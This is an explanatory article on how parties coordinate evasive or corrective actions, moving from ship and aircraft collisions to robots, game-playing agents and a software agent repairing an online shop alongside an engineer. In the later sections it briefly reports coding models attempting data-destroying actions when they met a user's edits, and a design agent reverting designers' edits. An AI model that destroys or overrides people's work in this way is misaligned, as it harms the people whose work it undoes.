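Turns must also be large enough for the other crew to notice by eye or on radar. After three minutes at 20 knots, a ship that turned by 4 degrees is about 130 metres from its original course, while one that turned by 30 degrees is more than 900 metres from it. The regulations warn against a series of small changes for this reason. Ships in sight of each other also signal their turns with a horn or whistle, using one short blast for right and two for left.

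#### The Andrea Doria and the Stockholm

The passenger ships *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* collided off Nantucket, Massachusetts, on 25 July 1956. They were approaching from nearly opposite directions, the *Andrea Doria* in fog, and each crew had seen the other ship on radar well in advance.

The *Andrea Doria*'s captain concluded that the *Stockholm* would pass on the right, and turned about 4 degrees left to leave more room. The officer in charge of the *Stockholm* expected to pass on the left, and turned about 20 degrees right for the same reason. Both turns took the ships toward the same side. When the crews realised how close they were, the *Andrea Doria* turned hard left and the *Stockholm* turned farther right, and its bow struck the *Andrea Doria*'s side. Fifty-one people died, and the *Andrea Doria* sank the next morning.

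The crews' accounts of what they had seen on radar can't both be right, and the owners settled out of court before any ruling on fault. But either ship's turn could have prevented the collision if the other ship had kept its course. Unlike two drivers who meet over a hill, the crews had many minutes to coordinate, but neither knew what the other intended. The *Andrea Doria*'s first turn was too small to show up clearly on radar, and the ships didn't contact each other by radio.

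The head-on rule of the time applied only to ships in sight of each other, so it didn't settle which way to turn in fog. Under today's regulations, a crew that has detected a ship ahead by radar alone should avoid turning left, unless they are overtaking it.

### What carries over to roads

Roads differ from the air and the sea in ways that make most of these solutions harder to use.

| | Airliners | Ships | Road users |
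|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | 36 seconds from the advisory at Überlingen | Usually minutes | 1.5 seconds in the head-on example |
| Main way out | Up or down | Usually a right turn | Braking, or steering to whichever side is open |
| Who responds | Trained pilots | Trained officers | Anyone, including children |
| How each learns the other's choice | Radio message | Shared rule and visible turn | Mostly by watching |

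TCAS allows a pilot five seconds to start responding, and in 2002 it needed at least nine seconds before it could reverse an instruction. Both are longer than the whole head-on encounter. High-flying aircraft also usually have free space above and below, so "climb" and "descend" are nearly always available. On a road, a rule to go right fails where there is a wall on the right. Unlike aircraft, cars can stop, so braking in lane is an option.

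Training doesn't ensure that pilots follow their advisories. The pilots over Japan and Germany were experienced professionals, but two of the four crews went against theirs. In both cases a controller had given the crew a conflicting instruction, and the rules weren't clear about which to follow. An automated vehicle could face a similar conflict between its emergency planner, a remote operator and a police officer waving it forward, so its designers need to decide in advance which one takes priority.

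#### Messages between vehicles

TCAS can't protect an aircraft from another that has no working transponder, and most people on roads don't carry anything equivalent. Even among vehicles, coverage grows slowly. If 30% of vehicles had compatible radios, both vehicles would have one in only 9% of random encounters. In 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring such radios in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023.

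The cars that do have them mostly broadcast their own position, speed and braking, up to ten times a second. Volkswagen has used such messages in the Golf to warn drivers of hazards since the model's 2019 redesign. With *maneuver coordination*, vehicles also share their planned maneuvers and can send each other requests to make room. The standards body SAE International published a protocol for this, J3186, in 2023, and its European counterpart ETSI has been working on a similar service.

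Trials have concentrated on planned maneuvers. In the German project IMAGinE, which ended in 2022, carmakers and suppliers tested cars and lorries that negotiated motorway merges, turns at junctions and overtaking on country roads. The US Federal Highway Administration's CARMA programme has also tested merging and driving in convoy. A vehicle that gets no answer during these maneuvers can usually wait, so the trials are useful for preventing emergencies but are weak evidence that messages would work when a crash is a second away.

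In principle, two automated vehicles could agree in time on which way to swerve. Suppose in the head-on example both start swerving toward the same side after 0.05 seconds, and each receives the other's plan a tenth of a second later. If the vehicle with the higher identification number then switches sides, as in TCAS, it will have moved only 3 centimetres the wrong way. Each vehicle would have to trust the message and know its own position accurately, since an error of 2 metres equals the width of a car.

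A human driver can't use a message that quickly because, as with an external display, responding to it would take almost as long as responding to the danger itself. Messages from the human's car could still help the automated vehicle, which has to recognise a swerve almost at once if it waits for the human to choose a side. If the human-driven car broadcast its steering angle ten times a second, the automated vehicle could detect the swerve within about a tenth of a second, often before the car had visibly moved.

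## What follows for AI agents that act near people?

An *AI agent*, such as a robot that hands someone a cup or a program that updates a website, carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself. The lesson from the road applies to such an agent if it acts on the same thing as a person, the two start within one response time of each other, and neither can see the other's plan.

The problem doesn't arise for a chatbot that drafts a letter and waits for approval, because it never acts at the same time as its user. When an agent does act at the same time as a person, the person can take much longer to notice what it has done and adjust than a driver would on the road. This may take several minutes if the only sign is a chart that updates slowly.

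### Robots that share a space with people

A robot and a walker who meet in a hallway satisfy all three conditions, unless the robot's movement shows early which side it will take. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot's behavior should become more predictable as its uncertainty grows. The robot can favor speed when people's movements are easy to forecast, but otherwise it should move the way people expect. In conditions its developers haven't tested, it should use a simple fallback that people recognize. If its intent is still unclear, it should openly yield or ask.

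They apply this to a robot that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. The robot predicts the contact force *F* and compares it with the maximum safe force for this patient, *F*<sub>max</sub>. The safety margin is 1 − *F*/*F*<sub>max</sub>. Because the prediction may be wrong, the robot uses a cautious estimate of the margin, set so that the real margin is lower in at most a small share of trials. If the estimate is above zero, the robot can go ahead. Otherwise, it must choose another action or fall back.

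In an invented example, the limit is 50 newtons and the robot predicts a force of 30, which gives a margin of 0.4. If the force reaches 60 newtons or more one time in 20, and the designers accept a 5% risk of overestimating the margin, the cautious estimate of the margin is −0.2 and the robot must fall back.

The proposal resembles having a vehicle brake in its lane by default and swerve only when it is confident enough, and it has similar weaknesses. A predictable fallback can still be the wrong action. For example, a robot that always pulls back will spill the water if the patient already has half a grip on the cup. The margin also depends on how patients react to the robot's movements, so trials with people who keep still could make the margin look safer than it is.

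The paper presents a framework and a research agenda, with no new experiments. Some parts rest on earlier tests, but the paper doesn't show that becoming more predictable under uncertainty prevents injuries.

One experiment suggests that designers can't rely on people to step in at the right moment. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm onto a new path at any time. The arm was heading for the right hole in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

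People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the worse arm and were more likely to make unnecessary ones to the better arm. The team had expected the reverse, that people would trust the better arm too much and miss some of its mistakes, and would correct the worse arm when it didn't need it. An unnecessary correction is like an occupant grabbing the wheel during a correct swerve, but the robot arm moved slowly enough for people to guide it by hand, and a mistake only misplaced a shape.

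### Agents that have to work with strangers

An agent can also learn to coordinate through practice, but it may pick up habits that only its practice partner shares. In *self-play*, that partner is a copy of the agent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested such agents in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move at the same time in a small shared kitchen and score points by delivering soup.

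One kitchen is a ring, so cooks who go round it in opposite directions get in each other's way. The self-play agents usually expected one particular direction for each part of the job. People had no such preference, and the agents often walked into them and kept doing so until the person gave way.

Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one of three types of agent. The first type had trained by self-play, the second with a small group of other agents, and the third with a model of human play based on recorded games. The third type scored significantly higher than the other two. But the researchers had left out 41 games, including some in which players mostly got in the agent's way, apparently to test it. When they included the uncooperative games, the third type's advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

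#### Avoiding arbitrary habits

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to stop agents from relying on habits that a stranger couldn't guess. In their example, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Partners who have trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Strangers can't tell which of the nine to choose, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11. If they both choose the tenth lever because it stands out, they score 0.9.

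Two drivers deciding which side to pass on face a coordination game with two equally good options. If they choose at random, they succeed half the time, so an option that stands out is better if it is worth more than half as much as a clean pass. Braking in lane may be such an option, and it doesn't require the other driver to brake too.

Hu and colleagues' training method, *other-play*, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game for each partner. In the card game Hanabi, where players give each other limited hints about their cards, the cards one agent sees as red may appear blue to its partner. A private code such as "red means play your newest card" then fails during training, so the agent learns not to use it.

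Self-play agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners but only 2.52 with agents trained separately. Other-play raised the average with separately trained agents to 15.32. In a small test with 20 people from a board game club, people averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

The method also discards information that people use. An agent that treats left and right as interchangeable can't take advantage of people's preference for one side.

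#### What later work has changed

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that self-play agents failed mainly because they had practised in too few situations, an explanation Carroll and colleagues had considered for their own agents and thought unlikely. An agent could fail because someone had left plates on several counters, which never happened when it played with its copy. The team trained new agents, again only with copies of themselves, but started their practice games from a wider range of situations. In the ring kitchen, the average score with a separately trained agent rose from 96 to 198.

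That was still 71 points below the score with a copy, the largest remaining gap among the five kitchens. Broader practice therefore prevents many failures, but it may not be enough when two partners must agree on a direction.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with varied kitchens and practice partners. In the ring, some of these partners preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise, so the agent couldn't rely on either direction. The team had 73 people play with this agent and five earlier types of agent in two kitchens, including the ring. People scored highest with the new agent, although it had never trained in either kitchen. They also rated it more adaptable and less likely to interfere with them. This is better evidence than scores from agents playing with each other, because people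 were moving at the same time as the agent.

General-purpose AI models can now do much of this without a special training method. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), several leading models each had up to two hours to write a program that would play well with strangers. In one test, a harder kitchen game where partners have to establish a habit as they play, programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 points when paired with a copy of themselves and 172 with a program from a separate run. Other-play agents averaged 121 and −3.

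Describing human habits also helped, at least with partners who shared them. Some Hanabi players follow a published set of conventions. When paired with a bot that follows the same set, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 without a description of the conventions and 20.25 with one. With bots trained on recordings of human games, the description made little difference. A rule that drivers should swerve right would likewise help only when the other driver follows it.

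Better models don't necessarily coordinate better with strangers. When Chirra and colleagues told models to write programs that would score as highly as possible with copies of themselves, the stronger models' programs relied more on conventions that an unfamiliar partner wouldn't share. The team tested the programs only with other programs and warns against treating the results as evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world. Mistakes in the kitchen games also have minor consequences, since cooks who block each other lose a few moments and can try again.

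### Two repairs that break a service

A software agent can meet the three conditions without sharing physical space with a person. In this invented example, an online shop releases a new version of its checkout. The new version expects prices in pence, but the database stores them in pounds, so a £12 book sells for 12p. An alarm alerts both an AI agent and an engineer. The agent rolls back to the old version, and the engineer patches the fault by converting the stored prices to pence. The table shows what the book then costs.

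| | Engineer leaves prices in pounds | Engineer converts prices to pence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the new version running | 12p | £12 |
| Agent restores the old version | £12 | £1,200 |

Either repair alone corrects the prices, but both together make them a hundred times too high. The junction poses the same problem, because two cars collide there if both slow down or neither does. If the agent and the engineer each independently make their repair 90% of the time, the prices are wrong in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, compared with 10% if the agent always leaves the repair to the engineer.

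Acting faster doesn't help the agent much. Suppose it starts the rollback 20 seconds after the alarm, the rollback takes two minutes, and the engineer's screen shows the change a minute after it finishes. If the engineer starts converting prices two minutes after the alarm, they can't yet see on the screen that the agent has acted.

Documented conflicts between agents and people's edits are less dramatic. OpenAI observed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits during a task. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This training wouldn't have helped the shop, because the agent there never reverted the engineer's work.

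*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict among ten professional designers who each shared a digital canvas with an agent. The agent could detect changes but not who had made them, so it sometimes misread or reverted the designers' edits. The affected designers avoided intervening again. The team then built an agent that tracked who had done what, and 12 designers worked alongside it during about a third of its 255 turns. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the tracking. Neither this case nor OpenAI's involved an agent and an engineer repairing a live service at the same time.

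### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is for the agent to announce its next action. A message sent 20 seconds after the alarm would give the engineer 100 seconds' notice and cause almost no delay. The agent could also wait a minute for objections, in case the engineer is about to act, but the shop would sell books at 12p for another minute. Neither measure works if the engineer isn't reading messages.

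A *lock* allows only one party at a time to make changes. Taking a free lock takes a fraction of a second, but anyone else must wait until its holder finishes, which is two minutes for the rollback. If the agent crashes while holding the lock, others must wait until the lock expires. The lock must also cover the whole checkout, because the agent changed the code and the engineer changed the data, so separate locks would have allowed both repairs. Whoever goes second must then check whether the price is still wrong, or the two conflicting repairs will still both happen, one after the other.

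The agent and the engineer could also agree in advance on who acts first. TCAS uses a rule like this when two aircraft choose the same direction. If the agent must wait five minutes for the engineer, the fault lasts at least that long whenever the engineer is asleep. Letting the agent go first avoids the wait but makes the shop depend on the agent's judgment.

An AI agent's best choice may depend on whether it or the person is better placed to act. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise this in a maze. On each turn, a model either moved its own marker or gave the move to a person with a separate marker. When the person had the shorter route, three capable models gave them the first move about 80% of the time. Otherwise, they nearly always moved first. A fourth model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, was not selective in this way. The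 human players were four of the paper's authors. Only one marker could move per turn, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both parties can act at once.

Requiring approval for risky actions is slower, but it can help larger teams. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026), adding collaborators sometimes worsened the performance of simulated teams that had no structure for coordinating. Giving teams shared memory and having one member approve selected actions improved performance, most clearly in teams of three. The 1,482 sessions used simulated people, so they don't measure how long real people take to approve an action.

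Finally, the agent could fall back on a known safe action, such as pausing sales. This takes seconds and works with either repair, so the agent doesn't have to guess what the engineer will do. But the shop earns nothing until someone has corrected and checked the prices. Some systems also can't pause safely. A system that routes emergency calls has to keep running, and a car that stops halfway through a left turn may still be in someone's path.

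### When an action can be undone

The comparison with driving fails when software can pause or undo an action. The agent can wait a minute for objections, but a car at 40 mph travels two-thirds of a mile in that time. The agent can also test its repair on a copy of the shop before changing the real one. If the two repairs still conflict, either party can reverse one within a few minutes. A cautious agent therefore loses much less than a cautious car does in the last second before a crash.

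The comparison holds better for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending money to a stranger. An agent that can do these things has more reason to wait for a lock or an approval.

Undoing a repair also takes coordination. If the agent and the engineer both notice that the book costs £1,200 and each reverses their own repair, the new version is running again with prices in pounds, and the book is back to 12p.
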